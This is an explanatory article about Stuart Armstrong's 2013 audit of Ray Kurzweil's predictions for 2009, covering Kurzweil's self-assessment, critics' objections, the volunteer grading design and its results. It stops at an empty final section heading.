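# Stuart Armstrong's 2013 Audit of Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2009

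## Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and his own score for them, 1999 to 2012

In January 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published a test of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. Kurzweil had made the predictions in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Armstrong divided them into 172 statements, had volunteers grade them, and posted the results on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The grades split about evenly between true and false, but Kurzweil had scored himself at 86% or higher. Because of this gap, Armstrong (2013) in *Assessing Kurzweil* called him an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

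Kurzweil came to forecasting through engineering. He invented the first optical scanner that could read any typeface, used it to build a reading machine for the blind, and developed commercial speech recognition systems. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, describes this career in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) before attacking the predictions. Kurzweil had concluded that most inventions fail because of bad timing. The invention works, but it arrives before the things it depends on or after the opportunity has passed. Around 1980 he began collecting data on how fast technologies improve, so that he could design his projects for the world that would exist when he finished them.

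### The law of accelerating returns and the 2009 chapter

Kurzweil calls the pattern he found in the data "the law of accelerating returns." As he states it in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), the basic measures of any information technology (its capacity, and how much of it a dollar buys) grow exponentially. His main example is computation, which he traces from the 1890 US census through two world wars and the Great Depression. No single device sustains this growth. Engineers improve one component, such as the vacuum tube, until they can shrink it no further. The search for a replacement then yields the transistor, and later the integrated circuit, each with its own period of rapid growth. Each new technology speeds up progress because engineers use it to design the next. By 2010 Kurzweil estimated that the price-performance of digital electronics was doubling about once a year, a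 rate that multiplies what a dollar buys by roughly a thousand in ten years.

Kurzweil applies the law only to information technologies, and gives razors as an example of a product it does not cover. He also does not claim to know which company, project or technical standard will succeed. These limits matter because few of the 2009 predictions concern capacity or price.

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* has scenarios for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil wrote the one for 2009 in the present tense, as if reporting from that year. One prediction follows almost directly from the curve: "A $1,000 personal computer can perform about a trillion calculations per second." Many more are about objects and habits, such as personal computers "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" and people creating most of their text by dictating to speech recognition software. Others are about society at large,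 including ten years of "continuous economic expansion and prosperity", a growing anti-technology movement, and wars in which nations mostly fight small bands of terrorists. A few are about what would still be missing. For instance, household robots "have emerged, but are not yet fully accepted".

To predict from cheap computation that people would dictate their letters, Kurzweil also had to assume that somebody would write good enough software and that people would rather talk than type. An exponential trend in hardware does not establish either assumption.

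### Two self-assessments

Critics started assessing the chapter's predictions before 2009 was over. In *Newsweek*, Daniel Lyons called the prediction of a supercomputer running at 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion operations per second) "wildly, laughably wrong". In a reply that appears in Foresight Institute's *kurzweil responds to newsweek*, Kurzweil said that IBM was already building such a machine and would start it up in 2012. Late in the year, a LessWrong post, *Disappointment in the Future*, shared a list of the predictions from another forum and commented that "it's not looking good".

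The dispute over numbers began in January 2010, when Michael Anissimov, who wrote the blog Accelerating Future and seems to have admired Kurzweil, listed seven predictions that looked wrong to him. Kurzweil objected that it was unfair to pick seven out of 108. He counted 102 of the 108 (94.4%) as correct or "essentially correct", his label for predictions that had not come true by the end of 2009 but soon would. In October he published a prediction-by-prediction report, with 147 predictions and a success rate of 86%.

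| Kurzweil's grade | January 2010 | October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 89 (82%) | 115 (78%) |
| Essentially correct | 13 (12%) | 12 (8%) |
| Partially correct | 3 (3%) | 17 (12%) |
| Wrong | 3 (3%) | 3 (2%) |
| Total | 108 | 147 |

In January Kurzweil had described two of the three failures as about ten years off, and the third as "just wrong" and tongue in cheek anyway. The third was presumably his prediction about a trillion-dollar company west of the Mississippi, by which he meant Microsoft.

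Kurzweil's totals depend partly on how he divides his sentences into predictions. He had written that virtually all communication would be digital and encrypted, with keys available to government authorities. In the October report, he counts the first half of that sentence as one prediction, rated partially correct, and the second half as another, rated correct. He also gives every prediction the same weight, however safe it was. He gets a point for saying that research on reverse-engineering the human brain would have begun, and another for saying that virtual reality would still lack a satisfactory sense of touch. For several predictions about reading machines for blind people, his evidence is a product from his own company. The product shows that the machines existed, but it reflects his work as a manufacturer as much as his skill as a forecaster.

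### How he graded

Kurzweil's most important rule is to allow some leeway on the exact year, which he argues is fair because he made his predictions at ten-year intervals, for 2009, 2019, 2029 and so on. He adds that when he made such predictions, his opponents said he was off by decades or centuries, or that what he predicted would never happen, not that he was a few years early.

He illustrates this with a $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor over whether a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation, by 2029. In a film that Kurzweil was making, an AI character fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil concedes that Kapor would then win the money, but argues that his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct", because Kapor never argued that the right year was 2033.

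This is a good argument against someone who says "never", but it is weaker as a rule for scoring dated forecasts, because it measures Kurzweil against his most dismissive critics instead of the calendar. It also fits poorly with his reason for forecasting. Rennie points out that if businesses fail because of bad timing, anyone who took the 1999 book at face value and built a company around self-driving cars or live speech translation could have been in trouble.

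Kurzweil also changed how late a prediction could come true and still count as essentially correct. In the October report, an essentially correct prediction is one likely to come true "in the next year or couple of years". By 2012 he defined it as one that came true in 2010 or 2011. He gave this grade to his prediction of a 20-petaflop supercomputer, although by his own account IBM would deliver the machine in 2011 and begin operating it in 2012.

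Kurzweil's other rules concern how to interpret the words in his predictions. He says that "common" does not mean "most" and that "commonly used" does not mean "ubiquitous". He also applies "personal computer" to more than the products sold under that name, since a smartphone or a music player is a computer and serves a person. On this reading, computers carried in shirt pockets or hung from belt loops count as evidence that computers are commonly embedded in clothing, a prediction also illustrated with a travel jacket that has 18 pockets.

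Three of his gradings show how much these readings could decide.

Kurzweil had predicted that most portable computers would not have keyboards, and he marks this correct because most music players, cameras, phones, tablets and game players do not have them. He says the original passage was clearly about devices that make phone calls, access the Web, monitor body functions and give directions, but few cameras or music players of 2009 did much of that. He also uses "portable computer" differently when he grades the prediction that people primarily use portable computers. His main evidence there is that laptops, which have keyboards, had begun to outsell desktops. Each grade is defensible alone, but the two are harder to defend together if "portable computer" has to mean the same thing in both.

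Kurzweil predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, linked by "body LANs", or local networks. In scoring this prediction, he describes someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player or a headset in their pockets and a computer and a printer in front of them. Many of these devices contain more than one processor, and he counts the cores of newer chips as separate computers. He gets "close to a dozen" and marks the prediction essentially correct. Rennie is willing to count music players and even chip-enabled credit cards, but he still asks how many people carry a dozen such devices, and how many of the devices are networked, other than a phone and its wireless earpiece.

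Kurzweil predicted that translating telephone software would let an English speaker and a Japanese speaker talk by phone, each hearing their own language, and that people would commonly use it for many language pairs. He writes that no such product was on sale as of June 2009. The app Jibbigo brought out Spanish–English translation for the iPhone that October and added Japanese, Chinese and Iraqi Arabic in 2010. He marks the prediction essentially correct, but concedes that how "common" the use was is debatable. Elsewhere in his report, he marks a prediction about machines that translate speech in real time fully correct, explaining that it refers to a translating telephone and citing the same app. The technology clearly arrived close to the predicted date, but the evidence that people commonly used it is thin, consisting of the app's popularity in online stores, mostly after 2009.

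Kurzweil did not score every prediction leniently. He had predicted that intelligent roads would steer cars over long distances, and he marked this wrong and about ten years off, despite successful trials of driverless cars. He also did not count his prediction of a trillion-dollar company as correct, though he noted that PetroChina had briefly reached that value and joked that Beijing is, in a sense, west of the Mississippi.

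### Rennie and Knapp

Rennie had only the January summary when he wrote his critique, because Kurzweil had not yet released the full analysis. He criticizes the predictions more for being hard to test than for being wrong. He argues that the clear successes tend to be unoriginal and that the rest have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". Kurzweil often combines a safe claim with a doubtful one. For example, he predicted correctly that computers would come in many shapes and sizes, but wrongly that people would commonly wear them as rings and earrings.

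Rennie's sharpest argument concerns a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. Rennie replies that if this only means that phones and other small devices would take over many of their functions, it had already happened when Kurzweil gave the talk. The 2009 predictions can be checked in the same way, since a reading that makes a forecast true should not also make it true on the day the forecaster wrote it. Kurzweil says that every portable computer had a keyboard when he made his prediction. On his broad definition that cannot be right, because by Rennie's account handheld organisers and smartphones had emerged in the mid-1990s and stylus interfaces were even older.

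Rennie also accuses Kurzweil of switching between loose and literal readings as it suits him. Three-dimensional chips are a good test of this because the two men agree on most of the facts. Kurzweil had predicted that such chips would be commonly used, and he marks this correct because most image sensors and microscopic mechanical devices use stacked layers. Rennie calls the chips a niche product and cites a market survey's forecast that they would take only about 6% of the semiconductor market outside memory by 2015. Kurzweil's own report contains a similar forecast that chips using a newer method of connecting the layers would take 6% of the whole market by 2015. Rennie's reading fits the ordinary sense of "commonly used" better.

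In March 2012 Alex Knapp of *Forbes* went through a dozen of the predictions and judged most of them wrong. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, welcomed his article and reprinted its favourite item, a forecast that computing would bring continued economic expansion. Knapp called the forecast "wrong in every way", pointing to the collapse of the technology bubble and a decade of stagnation. Kurzweil had already marked a very similar prediction correct, arguing that US output grew by about 21% after inflation between 1999 and 2009 and fell only in the last of those years. His figures support "expansion", with the "occasional corrections" he had allowed for. They give less support to "prosperity", since output per person rose by only about a tenth over the decade.

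33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) reprints much of Kurzweil's reply, in which he begins with the 86% and calls Knapp's analysis "idiosyncratic and biased". The New Atlantis warned its readers that Kurzweil was citing a detailed report without mentioning that he had written it. That is a little unfair, since he calls it "my report" further down, but the warning was still useful because the 86% was his own score for himself.

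Knapp and Kurzweil mostly disagreed about definitions when they discussed particular predictions. Knapp took bioengineered treatments to mean gene therapy, while Kurzweil included stem cell treatment for damaged hearts and many new cancer drugs. Kurzweil had also predicted that people would create most text by speaking, and Knapp said that this prediction was "not even close". Kurzweil had conceded in 2010 that most text was not created this way, but he had graded the prediction partially correct, and he now argued that text messages and spoken requests to Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, count as text. Armstrong found none of the existing ratings satisfactory, so he decided to have other people grade the predictions.

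## How Armstrong designed the grading, 2012 to January 2013

### A trial on ten predictions

In 2012, before asking anyone for help, Armstrong graded a small sample himself. He counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the 2009 chapter and drew ten at random. He took into account events up to the end of 2011, but otherwise graded the predictions as written. He read Kurzweil's own grades only after finishing.

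| Prediction | Armstrong's grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless links replace cables | Weakly true | Wireless parts had spread, but cables remained |
| People dictate most text | False | Keyboards were everywhere, and human transcribers were still more accurate |
| People do routine business by talking to computers | Weakly true | Siri fits well, but "ubiquitous" is doubtful |
| Computers are central to education | True | Evident without research |
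| Students talk to thin tablets | Weakly false | The nearest match was the smartphone, which at most half of teenagers had |
| Blind people have pocket reading machines | True | Products existed at about $600, though most could not read signs |
| Walking machines help paraplegics | True | They arrived after 2009 but within the extra two years |
| Intelligent roads steer cars | False | Nothing like them was in use |
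| The underclass is stable and politically quiet | Unclear | Concern continued, but stability depends on the measure |
| Virtual experiences are popular entertainment | Weakly false | Game consoles fit only loosely |

Five predictions were true to some extent, four were false to some extent, and Armstrong could not classify the one about the underclass.

He then used Bayes' theorem to estimate how accurate the whole chapter was. Let *p* be the probability that any one prediction is true. Armstrong began with a uniform prior, which means that he treated every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before looking at the grades. If the unclear prediction is false, the sample has five successes and five failures, and the probability of that result is proportional to p⁵(1 − p)⁵. If it is true, the probability is proportional to p⁶(1 − p)⁴. Armstrong gave the two cases equal weight,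 so the updated distribution (the posterior) is proportional to their sum:

p⁵(1 − p)⁵ + p⁶(1 − p)⁴ = p⁵(1 − p)⁴ × [(1 − p) + p] = p⁵(1 − p)⁴

Excluding the unclear prediction leaves five successes and four failures. The mean of this distribution is 6/11, or about 55%. With only nine usable results, the uncertainty is large, and the middle 95% of the distribution runs from about 26% to 81%. Kurzweil's 86% lies above that range, at the 99th percentile.

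Armstrong then changed some grades in Kurzweil's favour. Counting the virtual experiences as a success moved the 86% to the 96th percentile, and counting the underclass prediction as well moved it to the 94th. It fell to the 81st only after he changed a third grade, so that eight of the ten were true.

The formula treats the predictions as independent, like tosses of one coin, but they are not. Three of the ten paragraphs rely on speech recognition, for instance, so they tend to succeed or fail together and contain less information than three unrelated predictions would. Armstrong also offered another reading, in which *p* is the share of the 63 paragraphs that are true. That reading does not need independence because he drew the sample at random, but it describes only this chapter, not Kurzweil's skill in general.

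A bigger weakness is that all the grades came from one person. A reader who graded the same ten paragraphs from memory found only two of them even weakly true. Under Armstrong's formula, those grades would give a mean of 25%, which is 30 percentage points lower than the mean from Armstrong's own grades. The reader thought the main reason was that Armstrong accepted a paragraph if most of it was right, while the reader wanted every part to be right. The reader also thought Kurzweil would do better if his sentences were graded one at a time.

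### Recruiting the graders

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong says he sought volunteers because a single assessor is unreliable. He asked for them in a late 2012 LessWrong post, *Checking Kurzweil's track record*. By then he had divided the chapter into 172 short statements, nearly three per original paragraph. He asked people to say how many they would assess, to research each one online or elsewhere, and to keep their verdicts to themselves.

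He also advertised on Reddit's futurology forum. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine of them graded statements, according to the methods post for *Assessing Kurzweil*. These nine direct volunteers used a five-point scale: 1 for true, 2 for weakly true, 3 for cannot decide, 4 for weakly false and 5 for false. They could use the middle grade for cases like the underclass prediction.

Armstrong sent each volunteer the numbers from 1 to 172 in a different random order and told them to grade the statements in that order. One volunteer graded only ten statements, and another graded all 172. If volunteers had chosen which statements to grade, they might have picked the easiest to check or the most ridiculous. The random order made even the first ten statements on a list a fair sample of the chapter. Armstrong found three slips, such as a grade for statement 36 where the list had 38, and kept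 those grades because the slips looked accidental.

The volunteers knew they were grading Kurzweil's predictions, and the random order could not correct for their opinions of him. Armstrong argued that the predictions were too famous for him to find many people who understood technology but had not heard of them. Several commenters disagreed. One suggested questioning workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, and discarding answers from those who knew too little about technology or too much about Kurzweil. Armstrong replied that graders would come across Kurzweil's name anyway when they searched for evidence, and that a fairly famous name would attract more volunteers.

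He was probably right about the searches, but graders who learned the name that way would not have volunteered because of it. One person who offered to grade ten statements said in advance that a later Kurzweil book was so wrongheaded that few of the predictions were likely to be true. Another commenter stayed out partly because of a mildly negative view of Kurzweil. Recruiting on a futurology forum may also have brought in admirers, so it is hard to say whether the volunteers were biased for or against him overall.

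Commenters also recommended having more than one person grade at least some of the statements, with different pairs of graders overlapping, to measure how often graders agreed. Armstrong had not planned such overlaps, but his random lists produced them.

### The Youtopia exercise

Malo Bourgon organised a separate exercise on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* recalled that about five people took part. The volunteers used the same scale and most of the same instructions, but they chose which statements to grade. They could not overwrite someone else's grade, but they could add a second opinion in another column.

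The Youtopia volunteers graded 171 statements and gave second opinions on 33. They missed one statement, about animated personalities in spoken interfaces, and Armstrong did not know why. Their first grades cover almost the whole chapter, with one grade per statement, so no statement counts more than another. But each first grade is one person's view of a statement that person chose. The second opinions are weaker evidence of agreement than grades given separately, since the later grader could presumably see the earlier grade.

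### What the instructions asked for

Armstrong gave the direct volunteers seven instructions, which he reprints with his reasons in *Assessing Kurzweil*. Under the first, they were to assume a statement was about the United States unless it named somewhere else, and to count it as true if it came true at any time up to 2011. Armstrong allowed the two extra years because he thought Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format. The later date also meant that volunteers had to do less research into the past.

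A commenter on the trial had objected to this leniency, arguing that if everyone already expects a technology to arrive, the date is the only impressive part of predicting it. The objection is fair for the walking machines, but the extra years make it easier to compare the volunteers' grades with Kurzweil's own. He had allowed himself about the same leeway, so strictness about dates can explain very little of the gap between his score and theirs.

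The second instruction began, "A prediction is something that allows you to make a profit." Armstrong meant "profit" broadly, so volunteers had to ask whether someone who believed the statement in 1999 could have done better in life than someone who did not. Even a brilliant forecast would fail if nobody could have understood it at the time.

Armstrong also gave the volunteers two instructions about vague language. They had to decide what words such as "many", "most" and "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, which he said might be the most important part of the job. They were also told not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. Armstrong's example was the forecast "Two mighty towers will fall". Its meaning seems obvious after September 11, 2001, but an earlier reader could have taken the towers for two institutions, or expected a film of Tolkien's *The Two Towers*.

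Kurzweil had done nearly the opposite when he graded himself. Armstrong's rule is better suited to a published forecast, because readers in 1999 had only the text to act on. However, a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that misunderstandings do not cancel out. When a grader mistakes a prediction for some other claim, that claim is more likely to be false than true, because most claims about the future are false. Unclear writing therefore lowers the score, even when the writer had the right idea.

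The fifth instruction was to use neighbouring statements for context but grade only the current one. Suppose a forecaster predicts a terrorist attack in one sentence and the number of deaths in the next. If the number is wrong, the second sentence is false, however the first is graded. Armstrong left this instruction out for Youtopia, along with the seventh, which was to follow the random order, so Youtopia volunteers were freer to mark down an unobjectionable statement because the prediction around it had failed.

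The sixth instruction was that volunteers should not penalise a statement for being trivial. "Computers will get faster" was to count as true.

### Splitting the predictions

The paragraph on intelligent roads shows how much dividing the text into statements could affect the grading. Kurzweil wrote that such roads "are in use" mainly for long-distance travel, and ended the paragraph by saying that local roads "are still predominantly conventional". In his trial, Armstrong marked the whole paragraph false. He counted the remark about local roads against Kurzweil because it implies that intelligent highways are common elsewhere. In the 2013 exercise the two claims were separate statements. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, then asked in the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil* why they counted as two predictions.

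One commenter defended the split, arguing that someone who says "A, though B" asserts both A and B, and either can be true without the other. But in "A, because B", the claim about A depends on B, so it might be unfair to count two failures if both are false.

Another commenter replied that readers infer more from a statement than it logically implies. If Kurzweil had said only that intelligent roads were in use for long-distance travel, readers would already have assumed that local roads were conventional. His second sentence made this explicit but added almost no information, so the commenter thought it should not earn a separate point.

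The second commenter has the better argument, although the problem comes more from weighting the two parts equally than from splitting the prediction. A third suggestion was to give the combined prediction as many points as its two parts together, with partial credit if only one came true. That would work if the ambitious part were worth much more than the safe one. Under Armstrong's system they are worth the same, so Kurzweil gets half the available points on this pair for saying that most roads would stay as they were.

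Splitting can also hurt a forecaster. One commenter imagined four statements, the last three of which make sense only if the first is true. If the first is false, Kurzweil might count one wrong prediction where Armstrong's volunteers would count four, so it is unclear whether splitting raised or lowered the total. Splitting also means that percentages based on 63 paragraphs, on Kurzweil's 108 or 147 predictions, and on Armstrong's 172 statements measure slightly different things.

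### Ignoring difficulty

Armstrong told volunteers to ignore how difficult a prediction had been because he did not trust anyone to judge that afterwards. Even a revolutionary idea looks obvious once it has succeeded. He was also unimpressed by the objection that other people had anticipated Kurzweil, unless the objector could show how common the belief was at the time.

The comments on *Assessing Kurzweil* partly support him. The volunteer who had questioned the roads also listed some true statements that seemed very obvious, including that China would become a powerful economic player. Another commenter agreed about China, which was already the world's seventh-largest economy in 1999 and growing fast. A third thought the prediction only seemed obvious in hindsight, because China could have stagnated as Japan had, and challenged the second to bet on the next ten years.

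Some of Kurzweil's predictions were easy by any standard. In his trial, Armstrong had made an exception for claims that were already true when Kurzweil wrote them. He left this exception out of the 2013 instructions, so volunteers could give full marks to the prediction that local roads would still be conventional. The instruction about profit did not rule out such predictions, because Armstrong was comparing someone who believed a prediction with someone who disbelieved it, and a person in 1999 who expected every local road to steer cars within ten years would have planned badly.

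The same volunteer concluded from this that the percentage of true statements is useful for checking the score Kurzweil gave himself, since he had also ignored difficulty, but cannot show whether he is more trustworthy than other forecasters. That comparison would require knowing what other people expected in 1999. One reader remembered marking agreement and disagreement in the margins of the book as a high-school student, and offered to look for the copy.

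A commenter on the trial had proposed testing the graders for bias by showing some of them Kurzweil's statements and others the same statements reversed, for example that a technology would *not* be ubiquitous. If graders were unbiased, the shares agreeing with the two versions should add up to about 100%. The commenter expected a higher total, because people in similar experiments with horoscopes and psychic readings tend to accept whichever version they see. Armstrong's rule against giving the benefit of the doubt might have lowered the total, by leading graders to reject both versions of a vague statement. The commenter also proposed blinding the graders. Armstrong called the proposals a good idea but used neither in the 2013 exercise.

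## What the graders found and where they disagreed, January 2013

The nine direct volunteers made 531 assessments in total, and called Kurzweil's statements false slightly more often than true. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives the exact counts.

| Grade | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
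| Cannot decide | 58 | 11% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |

The two favourable grades account for 228 assessments (43%), and the two unfavourable grades account for 245 (46%). Armstrong reports 42% for the favourable grades, apparently because he added the rounded percentages. Of all the assessments, 60% were at one end of the scale or the other.

These figures are percentages of all the assessments, not of the statements. A figure of 43% could mean that the volunteers all accepted the same 43% of the statements, or that 43% of the volunteers accepted each statement. Armstrong blurs this distinction in *Assessing Kurzweil* when he writes that graders found slightly more than 10% of the predictions impossible to decide. His figures show only that graders chose the middle grade in about that share of the assessments.

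### Few grades per statement

Each statement received about three grades on average. One volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, graded all 172 statements, which was 32% of the assessments. The other eight averaged 45 each, or about two more grades per statement, spread unevenly because their lists were random. If each had graded exactly 45, about 15 statements would probably have had only Schaefer's grade, and another 43 or so would have had only one more. The audit therefore gives a much better estimate for the chapter as a whole than for any particular statement.

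Schaefer's large share could have skewed the results if she had been unusually strict or lenient. Armstrong checked for this by calculating percentages for each volunteer and averaging the nine results, which reduced her weight from nearly a third to a ninth. This changed the figures by about one percentage point. A rough calculation suggests that her percentages were within about five points of the other volunteers' average. The check is weaker evidence about the other eight, because a strict volunteer and a lenient one could cancel each other out under both methods.

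### The harsher grades on Youtopia

The Youtopia volunteers graded the predictions much lower. Of their 204 grades, including second opinions, 30% were "true" or "weakly true" and 57% were "false" or "weakly false". "False" alone made up 41% of the grades.

Armstrong and colleagues consider the Youtopia exercise less rigorous because it lacked blinding and randomisation. The lack of blinding is a weak reason to prefer the direct volunteers, who graded separately but also knew whose predictions they were grading. The lack of randomisation is a better reason, but it matters less than it might seem because the Youtopia volunteers together graded all but one of the statements, so they cannot have lowered the score much by skipping successful predictions. Their choices could still have affected who graded what, if sceptics left the plausible statements to others.

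The simplest explanation for the gap is that only about five people took part on Youtopia, so two or three strict graders could have produced all of it. Each person's grades reflect that person's strictness, which makes this a comparison between nine people and about five. If every assessment were independent, the 13-point difference in favourable grades would be more than three standard errors, too large to put down to luck. The missing instruction about neighbouring statements may also have contributed.

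### How far the graders agreed

Armstrong published the anonymised grades, but no statistic on how well the graders agreed. The nearest substitute is a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* by a reader who had just opened the data. The reader thought the two columns of Youtopia grades agreed fairly well on the 33 statements that had both, and that the nine direct volunteers seemed to disagree more. The reader called this only a first impression, and added that disagreement may be easier to notice when a statement has three or more grades.

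Some agreement would occur by chance. Two people who graded at random, in the same proportions as the direct volunteers, would give a statement the same grade about 24% of the time and agree on whether it was broadly true, broadly false or undecidable about 41% of the time. "Fairly well" is hard to interpret without an observed rate of agreement to compare with these figures, especially for second opinions that people may have given after seeing the first.

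Armstrong's 2012 trial shows more clearly how graders disagreed, because some readers explained their grades for the same ten paragraphs. Armstrong had found five of the ten paragraphs true to some extent. One commenter accepted four and thought that was generous. The strictest reader required every part of a paragraph to be right and put Kurzweil's success rate at 10% to 20%.

The strict reader was never more lenient than Armstrong on the ten predictions. They agreed that the predictions about dictation and intelligent roads were false, and nearly agreed that Kurzweil was right about walking machines. The reader graded everything else lower. If the differences came only from carelessness or uncertainty, each grader should sometimes have been more lenient than the other. They seem instead to have applied consistently different standards, and collecting more grades from the same two people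 would not remove that difference. The reader's verdict surprised Armstrong, who had thought his own mistakes were in being too harsh.

#### Wireless components

Kurzweil wrote that in 2009 "cables are disappearing" and that components such as pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard communicate by short-distance wireless. Armstrong marked the paragraph weakly true, although his own office was full of cables. The strict reader marked it false because, in the reader's experience, wired mice, displays and printers were still more common than wireless ones, and the world surely had more wired components than in 1999.

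Another commenter graded the five devices separately and decided that Kurzweil was right about microphones, wrong about displays and mostly wrong about the other three. Someone objected that most desktop headsets still had wires, and the two then discussed whether the microphone inside a mobile phone counts as wireless, wired or neither.

Kurzweil marks the prediction correct. He points out that he had not said the cables would already be gone, and cites the growing use of Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. This is a fair defence of the prediction's first sentence, which describes a trend. But the second sentence describes how components communicate in 2009, and most displays clearly did not work that way. A grader who gives the first sentence more weight can reasonably choose "weakly true", while one who requires both to hold will choose "false", even if they agree on which devices were wireless.

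#### Voice assistants

Kurzweil predicted that systems that understand spoken language would be "ubiquitous", would handle simple business transactions precisely, and would often have an animated personality, so that making a reservation would feel like a video call with a simulated person. Armstrong thought this described Siri almost perfectly, except for the animation. He took "ubiquitous" to mean that such systems could be found everywhere, not that everyone had one, and marked the prediction weakly true.

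Several commenters objected to that reading because fewer than half of teenagers had smartphones, iPhones were only part of the market, and many iPhones did not have Siri. One commenter guessed that only 5% to 10% of the Siri owners they knew used it daily. Another thought Armstrong had understated the case for the prediction, because almost every large company already answered its phones with speech recognition. Someone replied that those systems recognise a few fixed responses and do not understand language. The strict reader, who marked the paragraph false, had found that a local cinema's phone line struggled even with the names of towns and films.

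Armstrong graded this prediction at least as generously as Kurzweil, who marked it only partially correct and wrote that these capabilities were not yet ubiquitous and probably would not be for several years. Armstrong's 43% includes predictions graded weakly true, while Kurzweil's 86% excludes those he marked partially correct. Armstrong's definition of success was looser in this respect, which makes the gap between their totals more striking.

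### Why Kurzweil's score was twice as high

Borderline cases could explain some of the gap, but not all of it. If every "cannot decide" counted in Kurzweil's favour, the direct volunteers' total would rise from 43% to 54%. If every "weakly false" also counted in his favour, it would reach 68%. To reach 86%, he would also have to overturn about 100 of the 172 assessments that called a statement simply false. Kurzweil himself marked only three of his 147 predictions wrong.

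Predictions that came true late explain little of the disagreement, since Armstrong allowed about as much delay as Kurzweil did. If the 12 predictions that depended on this leeway were not counted as correct, the score Kurzweil gave himself would still be 78%.

A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested five other reasons why graders might reject a prediction that Kurzweil accepts:

- Kurzweil wrote unclearly, and graders mistook his meaning.
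- The predictions were vague, and graders read them less charitably than he did.
- Graders did not know about the latest products.
- Kurzweil thought that technologies were more advanced or widespread than they were.
- The two sides divided the text differently, or had different standards for how precisely a prediction must fit.

Another commenter expected the third and fourth reasons to matter less than the rest.

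#### Different units

Dividing the text differently could have had a noticeable effect, but it probably doesn't account for most of the gap. Armstrong had 25 more statements than Kurzweil had predictions. If all 25 came from splitting predictions Kurzweil had already marked as less than essentially correct, and all were false, Kurzweil's success rate would fall from 127 out of 147 (86%) to 127 out of 172 (74%). This assumption is already unfavourable to Kurzweil, but 74% is not a strict lower limit, because Armstrong might also have combined some of Kurzweil's successes into single statements.

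Kurzweil's own scores are some evidence that the way predictions are divided affects the result. His overall score fell from 94% to 86% when he went from 108 predictions to 147. But he was also examining the predictions more thoroughly by then, so the finer division may not explain the whole drop.

#### Products that the graders missed

Kurzweil accuses his critics of "ignorance of the current situation", and the trial has a clear example. The strict reader, who was grading from memory, nearly marked the walking machines false because they were unfamiliar, but changed the grade after following a link from Armstrong. Armstrong had asked the direct volunteers to research each statement, so they had less excuse for such mistakes, though some may still have missed a product.

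This explanation works better for some predictions than for others. Kurzweil had written that displays built into eyeglasses "are also used", and he cites models on sale in Japan and a US Army brigade that had used such displays for years. A grader who did not know about them could easily mark a true statement false. But if Kurzweil had said that a product was common, and people from a futurology forum searched for it without finding it, their failure would be some evidence against him.

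The commenter who listed the five reasons proposed a good test, which was to show graders Kurzweil's arguments and see how many changed their minds. A grader who changed a grade after learning of a product would have been missing facts, while one who accepted all his facts and still marked a statement false would be disagreeing with him about what the statement meant.

#### The meaning of ordinary words

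Disagreements about meaning probably explain more of the gap. One commenter objected to how Kurzweil counts computers, saying that a processor with several cores is one computer and would have been in 1990 too. The commenter also suspected that Kurzweil calls a thing "typical" when seeing it is merely unsurprising, and "common" when somebody sells it, regardless of its price or how few people own it.

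The second suspicion is too harsh as a general rule, but it fits some of Kurzweil's grades. He predicted that computers would routinely include video cameras and be able to identify their owners reliably from their faces. He marked this correct, citing some Toshiba laptops that offered login by face and several programs that recognised faces in photographs, though he described face recognition systems as available, "even if not widely used yet". The cameras were routine, but the claim about face recognition is true only if "routinely" does not apply to it, or if a few products are enough to make something routine.

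Kurzweil also predicted that most users would have servers in their homes and offices for their documents, music and films. He marks this correct partly because most people have a main computer for these files, and he also counts digital video recorders as servers, which they are in a loose sense. But most people with a desktop computer in 1999 already kept their documents on it, so on this reading much of the prediction was already true when he made it.

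Even simple sentences can be hard to grade. The commenter who gave the five reasons noted that "X is Y" might mean that X is always, usually or sometimes Y, or was Y at least once. Kurzweil wrote the whole chapter in the present tense, often without a word like "most", so graders had to choose between these meanings repeatedly.

#### Charity

Armstrong told his volunteers not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt when a statement was unclear, so some of the gap follows directly from the instructions. The volunteers may have been even harsher than he intended, since they could mark an unclear statement "cannot decide" but had also been warned against rewarding ambiguity.

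After the trial, Armstrong read the grades Kurzweil had given himself and found that Kurzweil had interpreted nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. Armstrong thought that Kurzweil might have been twisting his predictions, that hindsight might have made the successful reading look obvious, or that Kurzweil might have meant something different from what he wrote. Armstrong saw no way to tell which explanation was right. Dan Luu, who later graded a different list of Kurzweil's predictions and found 7% accurate, puts part of the blame on optimistic "rounding up" of facts and data.

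Favourable readings and unusual definitions are hard to separate, because a favourable reading depends on a word that can be defined in more than one way. Together they seem the most likely cause of the largest part of the gap, since they can change a grade from "false" to "correct" even when nobody disputes the facts.

Measuring their effect would require matching each statement to Kurzweil's grade for it and comparing the reasons. One commenter asked Armstrong for the volunteers' written justifications to try this. Armstrong replied that only about a quarter of the assessments had any, that some were very informal, and that the volunteers would probably not want him to publish them. One volunteer offered to share their notes but doubted they would help.

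## How the result was interpreted, repeated and challenged, 2013 to 2026

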